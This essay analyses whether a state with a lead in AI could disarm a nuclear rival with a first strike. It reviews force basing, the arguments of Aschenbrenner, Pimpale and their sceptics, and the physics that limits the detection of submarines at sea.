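# Pre-emptive disarmament by a state with superior AI, and why it may be less likely than assumed

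## What a disarming first strike is and what has prevented one

A disarming first strike, also called a "splendid first strike" in the strategic literature, is an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. No state has attempted one. For most of the time since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test ended the American monopoly in 1949, the main obstacle has been physical. The larger nuclear powers keep some of their weapons where an enemy cannot find them or cannot reach them in time.

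Artificial intelligence has revived interest in disarming first strikes. Some analysts argue that a state far ahead in AI could find and destroy weapons that used to be out of reach. Others doubt it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or AGI) would not make such a strike reliable against a nuclear state that had arranged its forces well.

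### Second strikes and surviving weapons

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war, and a second strike is the attacked state's nuclear retaliation. The ability to retaliate this way is called second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an 80,000 Hours interview, because striking first is suicidal as long as the victim can still inflict unacceptable damage. Mutual assured destruction is the situation in which two states can each devastate the other even after being struck first.

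A counterforce strike targets an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A disarming strike is the most ambitious kind, intended to prevent any retaliation, while a strike for damage limitation aims only to reduce it. Writers do not always distinguish the two. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes an attack on "almost all" of the enemy's launchers and counts it a success if the attacker escapes unacceptable damage. What counts as unacceptable is a political judgement, and pimpale allows that some governments might accept losing a city or two. That standard is much easier to meet than destroying every weapon, and claims about what AI could achieve often depend on which standard the writer has in mind.

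Under either standard, the number of warheads that survive matters much more than the number the state had before the attack. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the yearly survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed in January 2026. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about 18, and most Russian strategic warheads have a yield of 100 kilotons or more, at least six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Britain has a much smaller stockpile of about 225 warheads and keeps about 40 of them on a single submarine at sea. An enemy that destroyed all the others, about 82 per cent of the stockpile, would still face those 40.

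A state therefore gains little deterrence from adding warheads to a store that an enemy can hit. It gains more from survivability, which is the likelihood that a weapon and the means of ordering its use will outlast an attack. Both are necessary because an intact missile does not deter an enemy if its crew never receives an order to fire.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

Strategists distinguish a pre-emptive attack, launched because the attacker believes an enemy strike is imminent, from a preventive attack, launched at a time of the attacker's choosing against a threat that may mature in months or years. Kristensen and Korda use "pre-emptively" in this strict sense when they write that leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to launch pre-emptively, for fear of losing their best missiles to an incoming strike.

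Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both pre-emptive and preventive attacks. pimpale, for example, writes of a "preemptive 'out of the blue' strike" in peacetime, carried out by a country that has hidden its preparations. Nobody is about to attack that country, so in the older vocabulary the strike is preventive. Most accounts of a state using an AI lead to disarm a rival also describe preventive strikes. The difference matters because a pre-emptive attack comes during a crisis, when the target has probably put its forces on alert, whereas a preventive attacker can wait for a calm period.

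### How states base their weapons

**Silos.** A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Its location is rarely secret. Analysts using commercial satellite images have mapped 320 new Chinese silos in three fields, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the silos about three kilometres apart. Because silos are hardened and spaced apart, an attacker has to land a warhead close to each one. A missile that carries several independently aimed warheads can threaten as many as ten silos, so the attacker needs fewer missiles. Silo missiles are also protected by how quickly they can launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* notes that American ones can leave within minutes of a presidential decision. This makes launch on warning possible, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but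 before any warhead lands.

**Mobile launchers** are large trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile. They have little armour, so crews protect them by moving them and hiding them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the reason is political, because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the roads.

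A missile submarine in port is a stationary target at a known location, but on patrol it hides in a very large volume of water that blocks radar and distorts sound. In 2018 the Pentagon called its own submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable" and promised to hedge against future advances in detection, in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*. Each American submarine has room for 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that a missile carries four or five warheads on average, so a fully loaded submarine carries 80 to 100.

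Bombers survive by taking off before the attack arrives or by spreading out over many airfields, and unlike missiles they can be recalled. On an ordinary day they are poorly protected. American and Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and the roughly 200 Russian bomber weapons that count as deployed are thought to be stored at two bases.

The table shows how six states divide their forces among these four methods. The estimates are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026. I added the split of Russia's land-based missiles between silos and trucks from Kristensen (2026), and the number of American submarines at sea from the Federation of American Scientists (2018), which is now eight years old. For Russia and France, the last column gives only an upper limit, the number of submarines not in refit or overhaul.

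| State | Silos | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft | Normally at sea or dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 missiles, 400 warheads | None | 14 boats, c. 970 warheads | 65 bombers, c. 300 weapons at their bases | 8–9 of 14 submarines (2018) |
| Russia | 126 | 198 (c. 892 warheads on silo and mobile missiles together) | 13 boats, c. 704 warheads | 60 bombers, c. 200 weapons at their bases | At most 11 of 13 submarines; mobile launchers mostly in garrison |
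| China | 343, many perhaps empty | 132 intercontinental, 300 intermediate-range | 6 boats, 72 warheads | 20 bombers, 20 warheads | About 1 of 6 submarines; mobile launchers mostly in garrison |
| Britain | None | None | 4 boats, 120 warheads | None | 1 of 4 submarines, c. 40 warheads |
| France | None | None | 4 boats, 240 warheads | 50 aircraft, 50 warheads | At most 3 of 4 submarines |
| North Korea | None listed | Number of intercontinental launchers unknown; over 100 medium-range | None operational | None listed | No warheads deployed; c. 60 in storage |

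The warhead figures for the United States and Russia cover deployed weapons, while those for China cover weapons assigned to a launcher, most of which are in storage. China now has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either of the other two countries, but Kristensen and Korda think that only about 34 of its 620 warheads are with operational forces. The Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies. They add that it may have happened unobserved.

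A submarine at sea is not always ready to fire. An American patrol typically lasts 60 to 90 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and for part of that time the submarine is not in position to cover its assigned targets. The Federation thought that four or five of the eight or nine boats at sea in 2018 were on "hard alert", within range of their priority targets. This matters less for deterrence than it may seem, because a submarine that survives can sail to its firing position later.

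### Peacetime and alert

Concrete always protects a silo, but the other protections depend on what the target state did in the days before the attack. In peacetime, pimpale points out, the attacker already knows where most of an arsenal is: in silos, submarine ports, bomber airfields and the garrisons where Russia and China park their mobile launchers. Only a few submarines are in unknown locations. From this pimpale concludes that a disarming strike is most feasible when it comes without any warning.

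Within days or even hours of an alert, missile trucks leave their garrisons, more submarines put to sea, and aircraft relocate. Since 2019 American bomber crews have practised moving between a larger number of small airfields, some of them in Canada. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a way to increase the number of targets an enemy must hit. But an enemy with enough long-range weapons could strike many airfields at once, or find the aircraft before they can take off.

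Readiness also varies a great deal between states. Kristensen and Korda count 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). China, by contrast, stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, in regional depots and in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains, and special units would carry them to the missile brigades by road and rail. Analysts describe six stages of Chinese alert: day-to-day readiness, three classes of preparation, a preparatory order that sends mobile units to their launch sites, and the formal order to fire.

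In their survey of China's nuclear forces, Kristensen and colleagues do not regard this as a serious weakness. They argue that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension or conventional war, which would give China time to join warheads to missiles. They add that because the launchers are in tunnels dispersed across vast mountain areas, no enemy could prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles. Both arguments depend on China having warning. A launcher can't be used to retaliate until a warhead reaches it, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise could strike the depots and roads and leave many of the launchers alone. In theory, this makes China in peacetime the most exposed of the three largest nuclear powers.

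But the gap appears to be closing. American officials have said privately that the Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry armed missiles. The Pentagon also reports that Chinese missile brigades now rehearse rapid launches, and that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning.

Relying on surprise also creates difficulties for the attacker. A government that strikes in peacetime has to build and position everything it needs without alarming the target state, and pimpale concedes that a single success by the other side's spies could expose the plan. If the government waits for a crisis, it may have a better reason to strike, but the target will already have dispersed its forces.

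### What an attacker would have to do

Lalwani names three ways to undo a second-strike capability: destroy the entire arsenal, disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough that the threat of retaliation is no longer credible. An attacker facing a large and varied arsenal would probably need to combine all three, which in practice means carrying out five tasks.

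1. **Find the submarines.** The attacker must locate every missile submarine at sea and hold its position closely enough, and for long enough, to sink it.
2. **Find the mobile launchers.** It must do the same for each truck that has left its garrison, including those under cover, and tell them apart from decoys.
3. **Destroy the silos in time.** The locations are known, so the difficulty lies in hitting hundreds of hardened points before the missiles leave. Ports, airfields, garrisons and warhead depots belong on the same target list.
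4. **Delay or cut the launch order.** Nuclear command and communications comprise the sensors, command posts, people and links through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. The attacker has to slow or break that chain, and to stop surviving crews from receiving an order later.
5. **Intercept what is left.** Missile defences must stop whatever the target state still manages to fire.

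The attacker cannot work through these tasks one at a time, because the first explosion, or the first submarine that fails to report, may put everything else on alert. Every launcher missed in the first three tasks also adds to the number of warheads that the fifth, missile defence, must stop. One overlooked American submarine could launch 80 to 100. pimpale thinks a disarming strike could become feasible, but expects even a well-executed one to miss something and treats missile defence as the part that makes the scheme viable.

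The difficulty of each task depends on the target. Britain has no silos or truck-mounted launchers, so on most days an attacker would face one submarine, its communications and about 40 warheads. North Korea has no operational missile submarine, so the search would take place on land. The United States has no truck-mounted launchers, but it has the most warheads at sea for an attacker to find. Disarming Russia or China would require all five tasks.

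Alliances can lengthen the list further. NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so a state that disarmed the United States might still face British and French submarines. pimpale considers it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would keep that promise, but an attacker would have to plan for the possibility.

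## The claim that an AI lead would make disarmament possible

The idea of using artificial intelligence to disarm a nuclear rival is older than today's AI. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to make the Soviet Union's mobile launchers easier to target. Its expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, would have turned reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe the project and add that twentieth-century AI struggled with such work.

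Geist and Lohn's paper for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, followed three workshops in 2017 at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers looked ahead to 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target the forces a state keeps for retaliation. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because they thought an opponent could fool almost any machine-learning system with misleading inputs, so states could keep their launchers hidden. Geist and Lohn did not predict a disarming strike. They called the technology it would require "forbiddingly difficult" and worried more about a system that worked just well enough to frighten the other side.

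In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The essays are about the approach of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would probably give a state an advantage "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". The series was widely read in technology companies and in government. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale gives it much of the credit for a background assumption in AI policy work that the winner of the AI race will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival.

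Aschenbrenner's short passage on nuclear weapons contains several proposals. Better sensors and analysis would locate submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border unnoticed, find the rival's nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Finally, some new technology might deactivate all the weapons from a distance.

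These proposals rely on very different AI capabilities, so a reader could accept one and reject the others. Later writers have developed them separately. In some versions, AI analyses data that states already collect. In others, it makes known military systems cheap enough to build in bulk, or it invents weapons that nobody has described.

### Analysing data that states already collect

In the most modest version of the claim, AI improves only the analysis of what the attacker's existing satellites, aircraft and listening posts collect. Sam Winter-Levy, though a sceptic, made the case for this version in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that AI is good at searching large amounts of data for patterns.

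Using AI to process existing intelligence better needs very little new industry and is the easiest version to keep secret. Winter-Levy pointed out that a sudden improvement might be almost invisible to other states, because nothing in the physical world would change. A short lead might be enough, since a government that doesn't know its submarines have become easier to find has no reason to change how it operates them.

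Better analysis would help with only part of a disarming strike. It might find submarines and mobile launchers, but it would not destroy them or stop a missile in flight. It also could not find a submarine if no sensor had recorded any trace of it. In their discussion of RAND's modelling of attacks on mobile launchers, Geist and Lohn conclude that the attacking weapons would have to be based very close by, even with a fairly sophisticated AI doing the tracking. Even if the target state did not detect the software, it would probably notice new missile forces around its borders.

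### Building known systems in bulk

Govind Pimpale, the blogger introduced earlier as pimpale, has worked out the mass-production version in the most detail. He is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six requirements for a successful strike. Five largely match the tasks described in the previous section. The sixth is to overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

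Pimpale argues that all six are physically possible and that expense has kept them out of reach. If AI did most of the engineering and office work, he thinks, the cost of military hardware could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with an AI lead could then pay for several enormous projects at once. It could launch constellations of radar satellites to look for submarines and missile trucks, and send underwater drones to follow each submarine the satellites found. It could also put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop surviving missiles. In his longer study, Pimpale puts the number at about 100,000.

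The AI in this scenario can do most computer programming and nearly all office work that requires little expertise. It need not be superintelligent, and the forecast does not depend on better robots. Pimpale admits that AI is much less developed in electrical and mechanical engineering than in software. He also expects that, however quickly the AI thinks, the time people need to build test hardware and run experiments will eventually limit the speed of progress.

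Aschenbrenner's account of mass production is more extreme. He expects robots to automate physical labour as well, so that the leading economy might grow by tens of per cent a year and produce "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He supports this mainly with two analogies. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. When Iran attacked Israel with 300 missiles, Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of them.

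Neither analogy does much to support Aschenbrenner's claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could lose some tanks and still win easily. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, about three Iranian missiles got through. With conventional warheads that was a great success for Israel, but three nuclear missiles could have destroyed three cities.

Mass production also takes time. Pimpale's longer study estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to prepare a strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. It puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished building, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the gap may grow, because laboratories currently learn a great deal from each other's former employees and governments might stop this, and because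 a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster.

The relevant lead is the one over the target, which may not be the attacker's closest competitor in AI. Russia has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to depend on freely available models several years behind the best. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China can use its own AI to respond, but that Russia is more exposed unless a country such as China supplies it with chips and models. So a state might have too small a lead over China to disarm it but a large enough lead over Russia to threaten it, even though Russia has many more warheads.

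The main weakness of this version is that it would be hard to keep secret. A network of ocean sensors or a large missile defence would be visible to other states, as Winter-Levy noted, and they would have time to react. Pimpale considers two ways of dealing with this. The attacker could disguise what it was building, for example by passing off a system of orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space, though putting nuclear weapons in orbit would breach the Outer Space Treaty. It could instead build openly and hope that the rival would give in without a war. The open approach avoids the nuclear exchange but gives the rival's engineers years to study the system and look for ways around it.

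### Inventing weapons nobody has described

The most ambitious version of this claim treats superintelligence as a source of new weapons in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to fast-track all future military innovation, and compares a state that alone had it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Their examples of technologies that could give a state this advantage include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of drone, and devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe from nuclear retaliation too, and its rivals would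 be at its mercy.

The distinction is useful because much of the evidence for AI's military importance concerns only subnuclear dominance. A state can win a conventional war with better drones and faster targeting even if it cannot find its rival's nuclear-armed submarines. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that even if nuclear deterrence held, a state with a monopoly on AGI might win one proxy war after another, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over a distant ally. Those rivals would probably still take that risk to defend their own territory.

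Hendrycks and colleagues list capabilities that could give a state a strategic monopoly: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, a missile defence that stops all retaliation, and "unknown unknowns". They give no method for achieving the first three. A state might try to achieve those through better analysis or mass production, which would raise ordinary engineering questions. Only "unknown unknowns" belongs entirely to the version of the claim that relies on AI inventing something new. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that nuclear weapons could be deactivated remotely comes close, since he names an effect but no mechanism.

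Another item on the list, the "fog of war machine", could either weaken or strengthen deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase for AI that produces elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions and capabilities, and they count it among the possible threats to stability. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reports that Edward Geist uses the same phrase to argue that deterrence will hold. An attacker could use AI deception to hide its preparations, but a target state could also use it to hide its launchers.

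Nobody knows what an unknown weapon would require, so its advocates can make many different assumptions about it. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI rapidly improved itself. He writes that the first superintelligent systems might hack a rival's military and shut it down before their owner had deployed them widely. Such an attack would need few factories and could remain secret until it happened. Hacking is familiar, but nobody has shown that it can disable an entire nuclear arsenal.

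### The sceptics

Fearon, whose chapter was discussed in the previous section, thinks disarmament would require too many untested steps to go right at once. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expect threatened states to adapt, often with simple measures, but accept that very fast AI progress could outpace these states for a time. Geist, the co-author of the 2018 RAND study, argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI would make deception more effective and that parts of the search for hidden weapons may be impossible for any computer.

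Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could be right, but they point out that nuclear weapons may be hard for AI to interfere with because the technology is so old. The first warheads contained no computing equipment, and long-range missiles can run on technology that 1950s engineers would recognise. The weapons are not connected to a network through which someone could hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that carry launch orders.

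The strength of these arguments depends on which version of the claim they address. Adaptation is a strong reply to mass production, because the attacker needs years and the construction is hard to hide. It is a weaker reply to better analysis, which the target state might never notice. Deception is a stronger reply to better analysis than to mass production, because a convincing decoy can mislead a program that sorts satellite images but does nothing to stop a factory from producing interceptors. Fearon's point about untested steps applies to both. All these arguments lose their force against a weapon that nobody has described, because there is nothing definite to adapt to, deceive or test.

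### Whether any capability may be assumed

Fearon objects to this whole way of arguing, which he calls "AGI Calvinball" after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AGI may have any power the laws of physics allow, useful discussion of policy becomes very difficult, because someone can always imagine a threat that defeats every precaution.

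Fearon illustrates the problem with an imaginary exchange. If AGI could break into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival could air-gap the system, or disconnect it from outside networks. But suppose AGI could also brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or even the country's leaders. Fearon has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. He reasons the same way about missile defence. If AGI made the defence perfect, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory, unless AGI could also detect and prevent all the smuggling.

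Aschenbrenner cites the prospect of disarmament as a reason for the United States to stay ahead in the AI race. Fearon replies that if AGI conferred godlike powers, racing to get it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. Fearon says the only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary.

Fearon suggests asking instead what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics. It could not predict a choice that a general makes by privately tossing a coin, at least until the order goes out. It could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. It could not turn a brilliant weapon design into a working force without factories, training and thousands of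 small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

These limits are reasonable, but they leave more room for a disarming strike than they may seem to. For example, if a crew chooses its next hiding place by coin toss, AI can't predict where the truck will go, but a satellite overhead may still see it arrive. The limit on turning designs into weapons is a stronger objection to the mass-production version of the claim, but Pimpale already allows several years for that work, so the dispute is over how many years are realistic.

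A more direct reply to Fearon is that the analysis and mass-production versions don't assume arbitrary powers. Radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all rely on known physics, so critics can check Pimpale's claims by asking how many the attacker would need, what they would cost and how the target state could defeat them. Pimpale's answers may be wrong. Fearon himself assesses several of these systems on their merits elsewhere in his chapter.

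The Calvinball objection therefore applies mainly to weapons nobody has described. Even here its force is limited, because an invention that nobody can specify yet may still be possible. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A strategist in 1933 who considered only the weapons that experts thought possible would have missed the atomic bomb.

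One famous mistake doesn't tell us how often such surprises occur. People remember Rutherford because he was wrong, and they tend to forget the predicted wonder weapons that never appeared. The example is also awkward for the view that a lead of a few months would be decisive, because turning the surprise invention into a weapon still took a large industrial programme. Twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Manhattan Project absorbed 0.4 per cent of American economic output.

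AI might shorten that interval. Pimpale notes that it has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics. But a computer can check a mathematical proof by itself, whereas a new weapon has to work in the physical world. New inventions could also help the target state to hide or protect its forces, and the argument from unknown technology does not show that they would favour the attacker.

Goldstein and Salib take a position between the two sides. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underestimate how much AI could change the world, and the second most common is to imagine AI so powerful that nothing is too difficult for it. That seems a sensible way to treat unknown weapons. A nuclear state has reason to keep several different kinds of force in case an unforeseen invention makes one of them vulnerable, but an attacker cannot plan a strike around a weapon until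 it knows what the weapon is.

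## Finding missile submarines at sea

Even in a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find the missile submarines on patrol. Some analysts expect new sensors to make the oceans "transparent". Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in the subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". A September 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI and sensor networks could expose submarines by the 2030s. In the academic study *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) instead drew on four decades of work on undersea warfare to argue that missile submarines will stay hard to find. Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in another academic study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, after examining the main new technologies one by one.

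### Why seawater hides submarines

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar and nearly all other radio waves close to the surface. Light goes deeper but fades within a few hundred metres even in very clear water. Submarines can therefore hide from human sight, infrared cameras and radar, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) explains. Sound travels much further, and most submarine hunting depends on it.

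The speed of sound in the sea depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, and sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. In the deep ocean, this bending can trap sound in a layer that carries it for hundreds of miles. Elsewhere, sound may bend away from a listener and leave a nearby submarine in an acoustic shadow.

The same sonar can have a detection range of hundreds of miles in one environment and a few thousand yards in another, according to an article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, an American association. Stefanick cites measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan, where a small change of direction altered the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. Background noise in the deep middle of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia, growing ship traffic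 has recently raised the noise about tenfold per decade. In most of the areas that *Climate Change and Military Power* examines, warming shortens the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine.

### Sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits no sound, so the hunter stays hidden, but a single array of microphones gives only the direction of a noise, not its distance.

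How far away sensors can hear a submarine depends heavily on its speed. Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study of the distances at which American sensors could hear Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands. A line of microphones towed behind a ship would hear a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A long array on the seabed would hear a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine, HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic.

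Better software can't find submarines simply by making sonar more sensitive. A detection program classifies sounds as submarine or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If engineers set its threshold too low, false alarms overwhelm the crew, and if they set it too high, the program misses real submarines. Longer arrays and longer listening times improve this trade-off, but the changing sea blurs the signal.

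The best-supported use of AI in finding submarines is in passive sonar. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, which included quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and he calls the advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Stefanick finds that neural networks, the pattern-learning programs behind most current AI, work best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but still become less reliable as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Even Pimpale expects submarines to keep their advantage if only sonar improves.

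Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret. Higher-frequency systems have a shorter range, and Stefanick gives 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one in the Yellow Sea. AI could help pick out faint echoes, but the pulse would still reveal the hunter. A submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, and can then leave the area. Coatings that absorb sound also weaken the echo.

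### Magnetism and other short-range signals

A missile submarine's steel hull, about 170 metres long, distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick puts the range at which this distortion can be detected at about one kilometre. Pimpale cites a Chinese detector from 2017, built around superconducting quantum devices, that could detect it at six kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sixfold increase in range requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Going from 6 to 60 kilometres would require another thousandfold improvement. A detector that sensitive would also be easier to fool with decoys.

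Electric fields are even less useful, because natural noise masks them beyond tens of metres. Gravity measurements seem to offer no advantage over magnetic ones.

Pimpale is more hopeful about detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in enormous numbers and that no shield can stop. Nearly all of them also pass through detectors, so Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino observatory, uses about 50,000 tons of water to detect a few. Pimpale points to a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a three-kilogram target. But the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of its distance from the reactor, and he acknowledges that his idea for much smaller detectors relies on a quantum effect that may not be physically possible.

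### Searching from space

Magnetic sensors and most sonars are useful only when the searcher already knows roughly where a submarine is. Satellites could in principle search whole oceans, which makes them the greatest potential threat to American submarines.

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image, even at night and through cloud. It cannot image anything underwater, but it might detect the disturbance a submarine causes at the surface. *Detection of Ship Wakes in SAR Imagery Using Cauchy Regularisation* (2020) distinguishes four patterns behind surface ships: the familiar V of waves, a narrower V, a dark streak of turbulence, and internal waves, which travel along the boundaries between layers of water.

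A vessel's V-shaped surface wake weakens very quickly as the vessel goes deeper. In standard wave theory, the longest waves that keep pace with an object moving at speed *U* have a wavelength of 2π*U*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The motion of the water under such a wave shrinks by a factor of about 500 for each wavelength of depth. At 20 knots the wavelength is about 68 metres, so an object 100 metres down raises waves roughly a ten-thousandth as strong as it would at the surface. At 5 knots the wavelength is only about 4 metres, and an object at the same depth raises practically no waves.

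Internal waves and turbulence can reach the surface from further down. *Submerged turbulence detection with optical satellites* (2007) links patterns in satellite images to turbulence from an underwater diffuser, an outlet that spreads discharged water. But the diffuser stayed in one place, and the researchers could compare the images with readings from temperature sensors in the water nearby. A satellite search for a submarine would have neither advantage.

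Pimpale calls wake detection highly promising, mainly because it depends on signal processing and ocean modelling that AI could speed up. He accepts that it works best against shallow or fast submarines. The physics literature suggests that this limitation is decisive, since a submarine's captain controls its speed and depth. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation study in which a submerged body's wake could show up in radar images, but the chance of detection fell dramatically at low speed, at greater depth or in strong wind. American and Soviet scientists had worked on the problem since the 1970s, yet in 2025 Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could reliably find slow, deep submarines without too many false alarms. In 2026, Sanchez also found no real gain from sensors in space.

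**Lasers.** Lidar fires a pulse of laser light into the water and measures what comes back. Pimpale writes that it can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface and that China is developing a version that reaches 500 metres. The light weakens exponentially with distance, and it has to travel down and back. In the clearest ocean water, blue light loses roughly 2 per cent of its strength per metre, so about one part in 3,000 survives the round trip to 200 metres and about two parts in a billion survive the round trip to 500. In coastal water, where the loss can be 10 per cent per metre, less than one part in a billion billion would return from 200 metres. Detection at 200 metres is therefore conceivable in the clearest water but not in murky coastal seas.

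Stefanick calculates that a satellite, which passes over the sea at about 7 kilometres a second, must fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second to place three on an object ten metres wide. At one joule per pulse, that takes a two-kilowatt laser, which is powerful but weaker than a laser weapon. Coverage is a bigger difficulty. A beam ten metres wide would sweep about 6,000 square kilometres a day, and would need more than four years to cover 10 million square kilometres once. Covering that area daily would take over 1,600 beams. The mass production that Pimpale expects might supply them, but he concedes that other states would recognise the purpose of a lidar constellation and probably raise their alert levels.

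Clouds also block lidar, and on average they cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for good weather. But if five submarines were in places with independent weather, each clear half the time, all five would be under clear skies on only about 3 per cent of days. If each place were cloudy 80 per cent of the time, that would fall to about one day in 3,000.

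### From a sighting to a sinking

Even a perfect sighting soon goes out of date. A submarine moving at 5 knots (nautical miles per hour) can travel 120 nautical miles in a day. If nobody knows its direction, it could then be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 120 nautical miles, which covers about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. After another day, the area is four times as large.

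The main tool for finding missile submarines is the attack submarine, a nuclear-powered submarine built to sink ships and other submarines. Stefanick assumes that one moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects any target within 10 kilometres, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. At that rate, it would take about a month to search the 24-hour circle. But after 24 hours the circle is growing by nearly 13,000 square kilometres an hour. Searching as fast as the circle grows would take about 65 attack submarines, and the United States had 50 in 2022. Aircraft can search faster, but they can't do so safely near a rival's coast.

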